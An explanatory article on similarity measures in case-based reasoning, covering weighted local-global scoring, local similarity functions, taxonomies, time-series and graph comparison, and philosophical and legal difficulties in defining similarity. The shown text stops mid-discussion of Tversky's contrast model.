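# Similarity Measures in Case-Based Reasoning and the Encoding of Experts' Implicit Knowledge

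## What is case-based reasoning, and where does similarity come in?

Case-based reasoning is an artificial intelligence method that solves a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing its solution. It grew out of Roger Schank's work on human memory in the early 1980s, and developers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, technical help desks, planning and product recommendation. Much of the later literature builds on the survey *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), which gives the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers another patient from two weeks earlier, and uses that patient's diagnosis and treatment to decide what to do now. Aamodt and Plaza add that the memory should come from a similarity of important symptoms, "and not the patient's hair-color, say".

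A physician comparing patients ignores hair colour without thinking about it, but a program uses whatever attributes it has, so someone has to specify which attributes count, how much each one counts, and how close two values must be to be considered alike. These specifications make up the similarity measure, a function that takes the description of a new problem and a stored case and returns a number, usually from 0 to 1. The program uses these numbers to rank the stored cases. Much of the knowledge a good measure needs belongs to experts who use it every day but have never written it down.

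Doctors sometimes do this kind of search deliberately. In 2011 Frankovich and colleagues at Stanford reported on a girl with lupus, heavy loss of protein through the kidneys, antibodies that promote clotting, and pancreatitis. They had to decide whether to give her drugs against blood clots, and *Proactive identification of rare diseases* reports that they had no guidelines or publications to guide them. According to *Dynamic Clinical Data Mining*, they ran a text search for similar patients in the hospital's electronic records and reviewed the results by hand. Children with lupus and the same risk factors had a higher risk of clots than children without them, and the doctors started the treatment. The clinicians chose which features made another child comparable, and the software only matched text. A case-based reasoning system has to make much of that choice itself.

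### The assumption behind the method

Stahl (2003), in *Learning of Knowledge-Intensive Similarity Measures in Case-Based Reasoning*, states the core assumption as "Similar problems have similar solutions." *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) reports a proof that this assumption holds in expectation for simple scenarios, and empirical support for it from many real domains. It also reports that several researchers doubt a stronger assumption that most systems also make, that the most similar case is the most useful one.

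Even where the assumption holds, a particular answer may be wrong. Stahl calls the approach "controlled inexactness": the developers give up the guarantee of a correct solution, and in return they don't have to write out a complete theory of the subject. This is worthwhile where no such theory exists. The first case-based system in regular industrial use, which Aamodt and Plaza describe, helped Lockheed load an autoclave, a large oven for heat-treating aircraft parts. Different materials need different heating and cooling, so the operator has to pick parts that can go in together. Only a few experienced people could do this reasonably well, and there were hardly any general rules to extract from them, but Lockheed could store past loads that had worked or failed. General Dynamics first wrote a rule-based system for selecting and fitting valves on ships, but its engineers found it brittle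 and hard to maintain. They replaced it with a case-based one, which cut the cost of handling these problems by about 10%, or $240,000 in less than a year.

A case is a stored past problem together with its solution and sometimes its outcome. Stahl writes it as a pair $c = (d, l)$, where $d$ is a list of attribute values that describe the problem and $l$, the "lesson", is a list of values that hold the solution and anything else that might help someone reuse it. A query describes a new problem and is the same kind of pair, with every value in $l$ still undefined. The case base is the finite set of cases available for comparison.

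The selfBACK project, an app for people with low back pain, illustrates these definitions. In *A Decision Support System to Enhance Self-Management of Low Back Pain*, Mork and Bach (2018) describe a case as a patient's characteristics, such as age, pain history, sleep, mood and fear of movement, plus a plan of activity, exercises and education. A query has the same structure without the plan.

### The four-step cycle

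Aamodt and Plaza divide the work of a case-based reasoning system into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025), on software agents built around large language models, still cites this division.

In the retrieve step, the program compares the query with the stored cases and returns the most similar one or few. selfBACK builds its query from an initial questionnaire, weekly questions in the app and a wristband that records physical activity. The similarity measure ranks the stored cases. Bergmann, Althoff and colleagues, in a later overview also titled *Case-Based Reasoning*, point out that usually only this ranking matters, not the exact similarity values. The ranking matters a great deal because everything later in the cycle works on the top cases. If the most instructive patient's case ranks fortieth, the user will probably never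 see it.

Reuse means turning the old solution into a proposal for the new problem. In simple classification, the program copies the old solution, so the new patient gets the old patient's diagnosis. Other tasks require adapting the solution, for example by applying rules that change it where the two problems differ, or by storing the method that produced it and running that method on the new problem. selfBACK adapts the retrieved plan using rules and the patient's chosen goals. Writing adaptation rules takes more knowledge, however, and Stahl notes that many systems leave adaptation to the user. In those systems, the quality of the answer depends mostly on retrieval, and therefore on the similarity measure.

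In the revise step, somebody tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails. A program can occasionally do this alone. CHEF, an early system that devised cooking recipes, ran each new recipe through an internal model of causes and effects to find what would go wrong. Medical treatments can't be tested this way, and their effects may take from a few hours to several months to appear. Aamodt and Plaza recommend marking the case as unevaluated in the meantime. selfBACK can keep such cases in a separate store until the effect of the plan is known.

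Retaining means adding the solved problem to the case base for use in later queries. Failures are also worth keeping, as warnings. Some systems also adjust the similarity measure, giving more weight to the attributes that led to a useful case and less to those that led to a useless one. In principle, this makes case-based reasoning a form of machine learning. Stahl observed in 2003 that many systems, especially commercial ones, skipped the step.

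### Four places to put knowledge

The cycle describes what a system does but not where its knowledge comes from. In a 1995 talk, Michael Richter, a computer scientist at Kaiserslautern, identified four sources, now called knowledge containers: the vocabulary, the case base, the similarity measure and the adaptation knowledge. A medical example makes them easier to tell apart. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues built SupportPrim PT for physiotherapists in Norway and describe it in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders* (2024). The system finds past patients who resemble a new one and displays the treatments of those who did well.

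- The vocabulary is the set of attributes and permitted values in which the system describes cases. SupportPrim PT uses 29 attributes, among them pain intensity, sleep, mental distress and ability to work. Had the team left out sleep, no later step could have taken it into account.
- The case base holds the past problems and their solutions, here the records of 105 patients, which 22 physiotherapists helped to gather between January 2020 and January 2021.
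- The similarity measure holds a weight for each attribute and, within each attribute, a judgement of how alike any two values are. In SupportPrim PT a patient who is physically active five days a week counts as fully similar to one who is active six or seven days. A patient with no active days and a patient with one get a similarity of only 0.4 on that attribute.
- Adaptation knowledge covers how to change an old solution to suit a new problem. selfBACK has rules for this. SupportPrim PT displays what worked for similar patients, and the physiotherapist decides what to change.

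The 0.4 in the third item reflects a clinical opinion. Somebody decided that one active day a week versus none makes two patients more different than an extra day or two does when both are already active five days a week. Very little of this judgment is visible in the raw data.

Knowledge can move from one container to another, as Richter illustrates with two extremes in *The Knowledge Contained in Similarity Measures*. If the case base contained every possible case, the measure would need no medical knowledge, because the program could always look up an identical patient. If the measure returned 1 whenever two patients had the same disease and 0 otherwise, one stored case per disease would be enough, but whoever wrote that measure would already have solved the problem of diagnosis. Real systems lie between the two, and Richter advised putting as little knowledge into the measure as possible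 and as much as necessary. SupportPrim PT needs a lot of knowledge in its measure because, with 105 patients and 29 attributes, an exact match is very unlikely, so retrieval depends almost entirely on how the measure treats the differences between patients.

The containers also differ in how much understanding it takes to fill them. Richter and Aamodt (2006), in *Case-based reasoning foundations*, give the case base a special place because people can enter cases without understanding them. A clerk can copy out a patient's record, but setting a sensible weight for mental distress requires a view on how distress affects recovery. Stored cases do spare developers much of the slow work of extracting general knowledge from experts, which is the usual argument for case-based reasoning. But Stahl, who makes that argument himself, concedes that a similarity measure rich in domain knowledge brings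 the old difficulty back.

### The expert, the engineer and what passes between them

Filling the containers involves two roles. The domain expert is someone who knows the subject, such as a physician, a physiotherapist, or the person at Lockheed who could load the autoclave. The knowledge engineer puts what the expert knows into a form the system can use. One person can play both roles, but this is rare enough in medicine that researchers mostly assume two people. Stahl divides the work into two stages. The engineer first obtains the knowledge, typically through interviews, and then translates the informal answers into the mathematical form the system requires.

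The expert gives the engineer general statements, such as that sleep matters more than age, and judgements about particular pairs of cases. Richter sketched an exchange for eliciting these pairwise judgements. The engineer shows the expert two cases, changes one attribute of one case to match the other, and asks whether the two are now at least as similar as before. If the expert says no, the engineer asks why, and may learn that two attributes only make sense together. In return, the engineer gives the expert weights, functions and the rankings they produce, to accept or dispute.

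The SupportPrim PT team set the weights through discussion among authors with different backgrounds in research and clinical work. They gave mental distress the highest weight, reasoning that emotional distress influences how well treatment works and that physiotherapy may be able to change it. That reason can be stated and debated, but the exact size of the weight is harder to defend. Granviken and colleagues list the lack of a formal consensus method as a limitation and say that using one might have led to different weights.

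Stahl remarks that some experts have serious difficulty describing their knowledge, as opposed to applying it, and *Methods for a similarity measure for clinical attributes based on survival data* notes that physicians draw on past cases "either knowingly or unknowingly". Implicit knowledge is knowledge that an expert uses in judgement but has not stated. In *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, Bach and Mork (2020) write that defining a similarity measure is hard because it requires moving the implicit knowledge of domain experts into a formal representation.

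Their other complaint is about the output, and it conflicts with case-based reasoning's reputation for transparency. People often call the method an "open box", and they have decent reasons. The system can support its proposal by showing the user an actual past case, whereas many other methods offer only a prediction. The procedure is also familiar. Granviken and colleagues chose it partly because physiotherapists already recall similar patients and reuse what helped them. They also expect clinicians to trust it more readily because expert knowledge is built into it.

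Bach and Mork accept that the method as a whole explains a good deal, but argue that the similarity score explains very little. The score determines the ranking without necessarily showing which attributes raised or lowered a case, so they developed charts that break the score into its parts. Showing these parts matters during development as well as in use because, in their experience, experts contribute better knowledge and corrections when they can follow the reasoning. A physiotherapist who sees only that a past patient scored 0.87 against the present one cannot tell whether sleep, distress or ability to work produced the match, or which weight to dispute.

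## How does a similarity measure turn two cases into a number?

Most similarity measures in case-based reasoning work in two stages. They compare the query with a stored case one attribute at a time, which gives a local similarity for each attribute, and then combine these into a single number, the global similarity. Researchers call this the local-global principle. According to Stahl, it makes modelling much simpler when a case mixes different kinds of data. A developer can write one comparison for ages and a different one for diagnoses, then decide how to combine them.

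The usual way of putting them together is a weighted sum, which Stahl and Gabel (2006) treat as the typical form:

$$Sim(q,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot sim_i(q_i, c_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here $q_i$ and $c_i$ are the values of attribute $i$ in the query and the case, and $w_i$ is the attribute's weight. The local similarity function $sim_i$ compares the two values and returns a number from 0 to 1. Since the weights sum to 1, the global similarity also lies between 0 and 1. Each product $w_i \cdot sim_i(q_i, c_i)$ is that attribute's contribution to the score.

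### An example with three patients

Suppose a doctor wants to find past patients who resemble a new one, the query. The system describes patients by blood glucose (in mg/dL), body mass index (BMI) and age, and the case base holds two candidates, A and B. All the numbers are invented. To calculate the local similarity for each attribute, the system divides the difference between the two patients' values by a fixed span (100 for glucose, 20 for BMI and 50 for age) and subtracts the result from 1. The table gives the values, with local similarities to the query in brackets.

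| | Glucose | BMI | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 150 | 32 | 45 |
| Case A | 145 (0.95) | 40 (0.60) | 50 (0.90) |
| Case B | 110 (0.60) | 33 (0.95) | 44 (0.98) |

Patient A is close to the new patient on glucose and far off on BMI, and patient B is the other way round. If the weights are 0.5 for glucose, 0.3 for BMI and 0.2 for age, A comes first:

$$Sim(q,A) = 0.5 \cdot 0.95 + 0.3 \cdot 0.60 + 0.2 \cdot 0.90 = 0.835$$

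$$Sim(q,B) = 0.5 \cdot 0.60 + 0.3 \cdot 0.95 + 0.2 \cdot 0.98 = 0.781$$

If the weights of glucose and BMI are swapped, so that BMI counts 0.5 and glucose 0.3, A's score falls to 0.765, B's rises to 0.851, and B now ranks above A. The swap changes only the medical claim about how much a mismatch in glucose matters compared with a mismatch in BMI when someone wants to reuse a past patient's treatment.

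The order can change without a full swap of the weights. With age held at 0.2, the two patients tie at a glucose weight of about 0.42. So an expert who says only that glucose matters more than BMI hasn't settled which patient comes first. Glucose and BMI weights of 0.41 and 0.39 favour B, while weights of 0.5 and 0.3 favour A, and both pairs fit the expert's statement. This is a problem because, according to Stahl, experts can often say which of two attributes is more important but have trouble saying by how much. He calls the choice of exact weights "more an act of instinct than a well-founded decision process".

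The spans matter as much as the weights. With the original weights, a one-point difference in BMI lowers the similarity by 0.3/20 = 0.015, and a one-point difference in glucose lowers it by 0.5/100 = 0.005, so a BMI gap of one point counts as much as a glucose gap of three. Halving the glucose span to 50 doubles the effect of every glucose difference. Under the weights that favour BMI, this change alone puts A ahead again, by 0.750 to 0.731.

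Lenz, Malburg and Bergmann, in *CBRkit*, present a Python library for case-based reasoning with a demonstration that searches a large collection of used cars. The demonstration gives mileage a weight of 0.5 and the model a weight of 0.3, and leaves every other attribute at the default of 1. (The library takes a weighted mean, so the weights need not sum to 1.) The year of manufacture has practically no effect on the ranking, even though its weight is twice that of mileage, because years are compared with a general-purpose function for whole numbers that reaches 0 only at a difference of 9,999,999. A car from 1990 therefore has a similarity of 0.999998 to one from 2010. The code is meant to show the library's features, not to model how used cars should be compared, but someone who read only the weights would still misunderstand how it ranks them.

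Stahl distinguishes global weights, which apply to every comparison, from weights attached to a particular case and weights the user supplies with the query. For example, a shop might let customers say how much they care about price. To combine a user's weights with the global ones, the program multiplies them attribute by attribute and rescales the products to sum to 1. If the doctor in the example enters 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on top of global weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final weights are about 0.31, 0.56 and 0.13, and B scores highest.

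### Other ways to combine local similarities

A weighted sum lets a good match on one attribute make up for a bad match on another. This is often reasonable, but a blood donor with an incompatible blood group doesn't become suitable by being the right age. A developer can instead use the lowest local similarity as the global similarity. In the example, A and B then both score 0.60, A because of BMI and B because of glucose, and their other attributes don't affect the score. Using the highest local similarity makes one good match sufficient, which gives A 0.95 and B 0.98.

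Stahl lists versions of both that first multiply each local similarity by its weight. With the minimum, a low weight makes the product small, so the least important attribute tends to determine the result. With the weights that favour glucose, B scores higher than A (0.196 against 0.18), and B's score comes entirely from age, the attribute meant to count least.

There is also a family of formulas between the sum and the extremes, named after the mathematician Hermann Minkowski. The idea is easiest to see with distances, where a smaller number means a closer match. The program raises the difference on each attribute to a power $p$, adds the results and takes the $p$-th root. Cunningham (2008), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Mechanisms for Case-Based Reasoning*, compares the point (1, 1) with (5, 1), which differs from it on one attribute only, and with (4, 4), which differs on both. The distance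 to (5, 1) is 4 whatever the value of $p$. The distance to (4, 4) is 6 for $p = 1$, 4.24 for $p = 2$ and 3.78 for $p = 3$, so at $p = 3$ it becomes the nearer point. Higher powers give more influence to the largest single difference, and a developer who picks $p$ is taking a position on whether one large mismatch is worse than several moderate ones. (If the program applies the same formula to similarities instead of distances, higher powers favour the best matches.)

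All of these methods are limited because the combining function receives only the local similarities, not the attribute values. If high glucose meant something different in a 25-year-old than in an 80-year-old, no fixed set of weights could express it. Stahl proposes adding a "virtual" attribute, calculated from the others, to the vocabulary. BMI, which is weight divided by the square of height, is a familiar example. A weight of 95 kilograms means different things at different heights, and a measure that compared weight and height separately would miss this.

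### Comparing two values of one attribute

For numbers, most local similarity functions depend only on the difference $\delta$ between the two values. The linear function in the patient example is the simplest. Stahl's version has two parameters:

$$sim(\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \delta < min \\ \dfrac{max - \delta}{max - min} & min \le \delta \le max \\ 0 & \delta > max \end{cases}$$

The measure ignores differences below $min$ and treats values that differ by more than $max$ as completely dissimilar. For glucose in the example, $min$ is 0 and $max$ is 100. A developer who knew that the laboratory's readings vary by five points from one test to the next could set $min$ to 5.

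A threshold function drops from 1 to 0 at a set difference, which suits attributes where a value is either close enough or not. If that drop is too abrupt, a developer can use a sigmoid function, which declines smoothly in an S-shape, or a function with several steps. The car demonstration by Lenz and colleagues uses steps to compare mileages. A difference under 10,000 miles scores 1, a difference under 25,000 scores 0.7, and anything larger scores 0. If a buyer asks for 20,000 miles, a car with 29,000 scores 1 and a car with 31,000 scores 0.7.

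Polynomial functions replace the straight line with a curve. One simple form is $(1 - \delta/r)^k$, where $r$ is the full range of the attribute, and a higher degree $k$ makes the similarity fall faster at small differences. In *Similarity Measure Development for Case-Based Reasoning*, Verma, Bach and Mork (2019) choose $k$ from the data. They measure the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the values, and set $k$ so that the similarity is about 0.3 when the difference equals the interquartile range and about 0 when it equals the full range. If glucose had a range of 100 and the middle half of the patients spanned 40 points, $k$ would be about 2.4. Patient B, 40 points away from the query, would then have a glucose similarity of 0.3 instead of 0.6, while patient A's would drop only from 0.95 to 0.88.

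This saves the expert from drawing a curve for every attribute, and it ensures that the function distinguishes between the patients in the data. But the spread of an attribute's values is different from their medical significance. For example, patients may bunch tightly on an attribute where differences are harmless. Verma and colleagues offer the result as an initial definition, which seems appropriate.

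Some knowledge doesn't fit into a function of the difference at all. Suppose the expert looks at the ranking with B on top (BMI at 0.5, glucose at 0.3) and objects: a glucose value above 140 is a different clinical situation from one below it, so two patients on opposite sides of 140 should have a glucose similarity of only 0.2. The query has 150 and B has 110, so B's glucose similarity drops from 0.60 to 0.2 and its total becomes

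$$0.3 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.95 + 0.2 \cdot 0.98 = 0.731$$

A, with 145, is on the same side as the query, so it stays at 0.765 and is again the most similar case. The weights encoded how much glucose matters relative to the other attributes, while the rule encodes that a certain glucose boundary matters more than the distance between two readings. A function of only the size of the difference could not express this rule, because 135 and 165 are equally far from 150 and the rule treats them differently. SupportPrim PT also needs a measure that depends on more than the difference, because one active day more or less matters at the low end of its scale but not at the high end.

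The expert's rule also has a drawback, because it gives readings of 139 and 141 a similarity of 0.2, the same as readings of 141 and 221. An expert who noticed this might want to soften the rule near the boundary, which would take another conversation and another parameter.

**Asymmetric functions.** The function in the car demonstration uses the absolute difference in mileage, so it penalises a car for being better than requested. A car with 1,000 miles scores 0.7 for the buyer who asked for 20,000 and ranks below the car with 29,000 on that attribute, though few buyers would rank them that way.

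An asymmetric function treats values above the requested one differently from values below it. In Stahl's example, a customer who names a price usually means it as a maximum, so a cheaper product keeps the full similarity of 1. A slightly more expensive product loses little similarity, because most customers tolerate a small excess, but beyond a certain point the similarity falls clearly. Stahl also lowers the similarity a little for very cheap products, since some customers will suspect poor quality. For a buyer with €10,000 to spend, a car at €9,000 would score 1, one at €15,000 close to 0 and one at €2,000 perhaps 0.9. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people's similarity judgements can be asymmetric too.

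A distance in the strict mathematical sense (a metric) must be the same in both directions. It must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Cunningham points out that some fast retrieval methods rely on these properties to rule out remote cases without comparing them with the query. A developer who writes a more realistic, asymmetric price function may be unable to use those methods.

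Symbolic values, such as diagnoses or types of computer casing, can't be subtracted from one another. If they also have no order, the developer has to enter the similarity of every pair in a table. Stahl gives the example of a shop that sells computers in different casings. A customer who asks for a midi-tower and gets a mini-tower will be somewhat dissatisfied, so the similarity is 0.7. If the customer asks for a mini-tower and gets a midi-tower, the similarity is 0.9, because the larger casing has room for more extension cards.

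If the values do have an order, the table can reflect it. Verma and colleagues use records of 403 students whose knowledge level is very low, low, middle or high. Neighbouring levels get a similarity of 0.5, levels two steps apart get 0.25, and very low and high get 0. A symmetric table for four levels takes only six judgements, one for each pair. A table for twenty diagnoses would take 190, or 380 if direction matters, which is a lot of work for a busy physician.

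**Taxonomies.** A tree of categories reduces this work. Bergmann's *On the Use of Taxonomies for Representing Case Features* uses a tree of graphics cards from the 1990s. The root is "graphics card". Below it are cards with S3 chips and cards with MGA chips, and the S3 cards divide further into S3 Virge and S3 Trio. Individual products are at the ends of the branches. The developer gives each category a similarity value, never lower than that of the category above it, and the similarity of two products is the value of the nearest category that contains both. If the root has 0.2, S3 has 0.5 and S3 Trio has 0.8, then the Miro Video and the VGA V64, both Trio cards, have a similarity of 0.8. The Miro Video has a similarity of 0.5 to the ELSA 2000, because the nearest category they share is S3, and 0.2 to any Matrox card, because they share only the root. For the six products in this tree, the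 developer writes five values instead of one for each of the fifteen pairs.

Another option is to calculate the similarity from the shape of the tree. Cunningham describes a formula by Wu and Palmer,

$$sim = \frac{2N}{N_1 + N_2 + 2N}$$

where $N$ is the number of steps from the root to the nearest shared category and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the steps from there down to the two values. The two Trio cards get 4/6, or about 0.67, and the Miro Video and the ELSA 2000 get 2/6, or about 0.33. No expert has to supply numbers. However, the formula assumes that every step in the tree is equally large, and in most hand-built hierarchies this is probably false.

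Bergmann also shows that a tree alone does not determine the similarity when people enter whole categories as values. A customer who asks a shop for "an S3 card" will accept any of them, so every S3 card should score 1. At a help desk, a user may know only that the computer contains some S3 Trio card, while the case base has a solution for a fault in the Miro Video. The user's card could be the Miro Video or the VGA V64, so the program can't assume an exact match. With the numbers above, a pessimistic measure would return 0.8, an optimistic one 1, and one that treats both products as equally likely 0.9. The tree and the type of entry are the same in both situations, so somebody has to tell the program whether the person means "any of these" or "one of these, but I don't know which".

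### How much knowledge is in the measure?

Stahl calls a measure knowledge-poor if it compares only surface values, and knowledge-intensive if it encodes a lot about the domain to estimate how useful a case will be. The Hamming distance, which counts the attributes on which two cases differ, is about as knowledge-poor as a measure can be. It cannot rank patients A and B, because both differ from the query on every attribute. Linear functions with equal weights do better and put B first, by 0.843 to 0.817. Adding the expert's boundary at 140, with the weights still equal, puts A first.

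Stahl says there is no clear line between the two kinds. A table can hold an expert's careful judgements, or it can hold 1 for identical values and 0 for everything else, and the software handles both the same way. Even in the equal-weights version of the patient example, someone had to choose the spans. So the distinction is best seen as one of degree, and it is hard to tell from a measure's form how much thought went into it.

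People seem to use both kinds. Stahl cites a 1992 experiment in which Suzuki and colleagues asked people to judge the similarity of positions in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs. Beginners mostly went by how the positions looked, while experienced players used more complex criteria that reflected what they knew about the puzzle. This is only one small, artificial domain, but the result fits the general picture that judging similarity well is part of expertise.

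Adding knowledge does not always improve retrieval. The expert's rule moved A above B, but the example does not show that A's treatment would work better for the new patient. If the boundary at 140 were irrelevant to the treatment, the rule would make the ranking worse. Stahl argues, plausibly, that domain knowledge should give better estimates of usefulness, but this depends on the knowledge being correct and relevant to the task.

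### Time series and workflows

So far, it has been obvious which values to compare, such as glucose with glucose. But a heart-rate recording or a stream of factory sensor readings is a sequence of values. To compare two sequences, the program must first match the points in one with points in the other. The local-global principle then applies, with the similarities between paired points as the local similarities.

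Malburg, Schultheis and Bergmann (2023), in *Modeling and Using Complex IoT Time Series Data in Case-Based Reasoning*, give an example with a light barrier, a sensor that registers when an object interrupts a beam. One recording has a value every 0.2 milliseconds, with two readings of "clear", four of "interrupted" and two more of "clear". Another recording of the same event stores a value only when the reading changes, so it has three entries.

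- Pairing the points one by one requires sequences of equal length. Here the lengths differ, and the similarity is 0.
- The Smith-Waterman algorithm can insert or delete points to make the sequences fit, at a penalty for each. It gives a low similarity because it has to account for five additional points. Without the penalties the score would rise, but so would the scores of many sequences that really are different.
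- Dynamic time warping can match one point to several consecutive points in the other sequence. It matches the single "interrupted" entry to all four "interrupted" readings and returns a similarity of 1.

In its standard form, dynamic time warping fills in a table with one row for each point $a_i$ of the first sequence and one column for each point $b_j$ of the second. Each cell holds the lowest total cost of aligning the two sequences up to that pair of points:

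$$D(i,j) = d(a_i, b_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The term $d(a_i, b_j)$ is the local distance between the two points, and the three options in the minimum correspond to moving forward in the first sequence, in the second, or in both. The last cell contains the total distance for the best alignment. For the light barrier, every step pairs equal values, so the total is 0. Malburg and colleagues use a version with local similarities instead of distances, so a developer can use any function that suits the sensor.

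Choosing between these methods also encodes knowledge. Plain time warping ignores differences in speed. This is right when two sensors record at different rates, but wrong when the fault an engineer is looking for is a part that blocks the beam for ten seconds instead of one. Malburg and colleagues guard against this by also comparing the time stamps. Schander, Schultheis and Bergmann report in *Explanation of Similarities in Temporal Case-Based Reasoning by Visualization* that many widely used measures of this kind contain little domain knowledge, and that knowledge-intensive alternatives exist but are rare in applications. They also note that different alignments can lead to the same score, which could not happen with the three patients.

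Comparing workflows requires a similar matching step. Zeyen and Bergmann (2020), in *A\*-based Similarity Assessment of Semantic Graphs*, represent a recipe for a grilled cheese sandwich as a graph. Its nodes are ingredients (two slices of white bread, 20 grams of butter, a slice of cheddar) and steps such as spreading the butter and grilling. Its edges connect each step to the next one and to the ingredients it uses. To compare two recipes, the program maps nodes of the query to nodes of the case, and edges to edges. It can map ingredients only to ingredients and steps only to steps, it can use each part of the case only once, and it can map an edge only if it also maps the edge's two end nodes to those of the matching edge.

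Two nodes of the same type get a local similarity from their descriptions, for instance by comparing the names and amounts of two ingredients. For two edges, the program multiplies the similarity of their descriptions by the average similarity of the nodes they connect. The global similarity is the best total that any permitted mapping $m$ achieves, divided by the number of nodes and edges in the query:

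$$Sim(q,c) = \max_m \frac{\sum sim_N(n, m(n)) + \sum sim_E(e, m(e))}{|N_q| + |E_q|}$$

Parts of the query that have no match in the case add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. Additional parts of the case don't count, which makes the measure asymmetric. Zeyen and Bergmann show this with a graph of nine elements and a smaller one of six elements that it contains completely. The similarity is 6/9 when the larger graph is the query and 1 when the smaller one is. Similarly, a query for a cheese sandwich would score 1 against a recipe for the same sandwich with ham added, which would be a problem for a vegetarian cook.

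The number of possible mappings grows very quickly with the size of the graphs, so the program uses A\* search. It builds mappings one element at a time, always extending the partial mapping with the highest total of its score so far and an optimistic estimate of what the remaining elements could add. If the estimate is never too low, the search finds the best mapping. For large graphs, developers usually have to limit how many partial mappings the program keeps, which removes this guarantee. A low score may then only mean that the search missed a better mapping.

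Experiments by Bergmann and Gil (2011), who introduced this model of workflows, provide some evidence that developers can build measures that agree well with similarity assessments made by people.

### Measures that don't compare attribute by attribute

Cunningham sorts similarity measures into four groups. Direct measures compare lists of attribute values, as in the patient example, and he expected them to remain dominant in case-based reasoning. The other three groups drop this attribute-by-attribute comparison to varying degrees.

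Transformation-based measures calculate how much work it takes to turn one object into another. The edit distance between two words is the minimum number of letters to insert, delete or replace, so "cat" and "rat" are 1 apart. Similar methods exist for graphs and images. Cunningham also includes protein and DNA sequence alignment in this group, including the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Malburg and colleagues describe in terms of the local-global principle. Both descriptions are reasonable, because protein alignment takes the score for replacing one amino acid with another from a table, which works like a table of local similarities. This table also contains the biological knowledge, so a transformation-based measure can be as knowledge-intensive as any other.

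Information-theoretic measures include a surprisingly simple one that uses file compression. If two texts are alike, a compression program can shrink them together to little more than the size of one, because it can reuse the patterns of the first text for the second. With $C(x)$ as the compressed size of $x$, the distance is

$$d(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min(C(x), C(y))}{\max(C(x), C(y))}$$

Suppose two emails compress to 100 and 120 bytes on their own. If they compress to 130 bytes together, their distance is (130 − 100)/120 = 0.25, and if they need 215 bytes, it is about 0.96. Cunningham reports that Delany and Bridge classified texts more accurately this way than by comparing lists of the words in each text. His own group had worked on spam filters that compared such lists and needed their words reselected periodically as spam changed. The compression method needs no word selection, but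 it can be 200 times slower.

Emergent measures come from extensive analysis of the data. A random forest, for example, is a collection of perhaps several hundred decision trees, each of which learns to classify cases from a different random sample. The similarity between two cases is the fraction of trees in which they reach the same endpoint, so two patients can count as similar even if their individual values differ. Cunningham and his colleagues found this more effective than a conventional attribute-based measure on a wide range of classification tasks. Neural networks that learn to judge similarity would also belong to this group.

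These measures differ in where they encode knowledge. With the compression measure, an expert has almost nothing to specify except a compression program that suits the type of data. The random forest learns similarity from the labels in the training data, so it can use distinctions that no expert mentioned if they help to predict the label. But a physician who thought the forest had rated two patients as too similar would have no weight or table entry to correct, and would have to change the training data or the attributes instead.

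## Why is it hard to define which cases are similar?

A physician who disagrees with the ranking can change a weight if the measure is a weighted sum, but not if it is a random forest. To choose the new weight, the physician needs some idea of what makes one past patient more similar to the new patient than another. This is hard to define for several reasons, which are not equally serious. Some apply to any judgement of similarity and come from philosophy and psychology, while others come from what case-based systems use the judgement for.

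### Any two things are alike in countless ways

In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the notion of similarity, calling it a "quack". *Understanding Similarity* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) explains his argument with a plum and a lawnmower. Both weigh less than 100 kilos, both weigh less than 101 kilos, and so on forever. Since any two things share infinitely many properties, counting shared properties cannot make a plum more similar to a peach than to a lawnmower. Goodman concluded that "similar" only means something if we add "in a certain respect". But once we name the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing, since saying that a plum is similar to a peach in having a stone only tells us that both have stones.

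The usual reply is that a program never uses the infinite list. Hahn and Chater point out that "similar in a given respect" can be restated as "similar in a given representation". SupportPrim PT, for example, describes each patient by 29 attributes, and once those are chosen, comparing two patients is ordinary arithmetic. The task also helps the developers choose attributes, because they want to find patients whose treatment is worth copying. Goodman's argument therefore shows that much of the work happens before anyone writes a similarity function, which Hahn and Chater accept, but not that case-based reasoning is impossible.

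The task determines which attributes matter more fully in some subjects than in others. In medicine, a team can usually check its choice of attributes against whether patients recovered. The choice is harder to check in law. In Donoghue v Stevenson, a woman drank ginger beer from an opaque bottle, found the remains of a decomposing snail in it, fell ill and sued the manufacturer. If a later customer finds worms, the old case matches if it is about decomposing animals, or about unpleasant foreign objects in things people consume, but not if it is about snails in bottles. Hahn and Chater argue that choosing between these descriptions amounts to deciding what the law is, so a developer has no independent right answer to test the similarity measure against.

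A fixed list of attributes may also omit something that nobody foresaw. Hahn and Chater's example is an heir who murdered the person he was to inherit from. The rules of inheritance, read literally, gave him the estate, but the court refused on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. A program that compared this case with earlier inheritance cases would find a good match on every attribute in its list. Hahn and Chater knew of only one legal program that did anything with unforeseen features, and it merely pointed them out to the lawyer. The others had no way to record them or left them out of the comparison.

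Adding more attributes in advance is only a partial solution, because a developer has to understand the subject well to know exactly which features matter, and those who most need past cases have the weakest grounds for choosing. HYPO, a well-known legal system, used a fixed set of dimensions and worked well on trade secret disputes, where the law was fairly settled. A similar analysis of government appeals in criminal cases, a much less settled area, may have failed for this reason.

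### How people judge similarity

Since people do manage to judge similarity, a developer might hope to copy how they do it. Psychologists have mostly used two kinds of model. In geometric models, each object is a point in a space, and the further apart two points are, the less similar the objects. These models use the Minkowski family of distances, as many case-based systems do. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed the main alternative, the contrast model, in 1977. It treats each object as a set of features:

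$$Sim(I,J) = a \cdot f(I \cap J) - b \cdot f(I \setminus J) - c \cdot f(J \setminus I)$$

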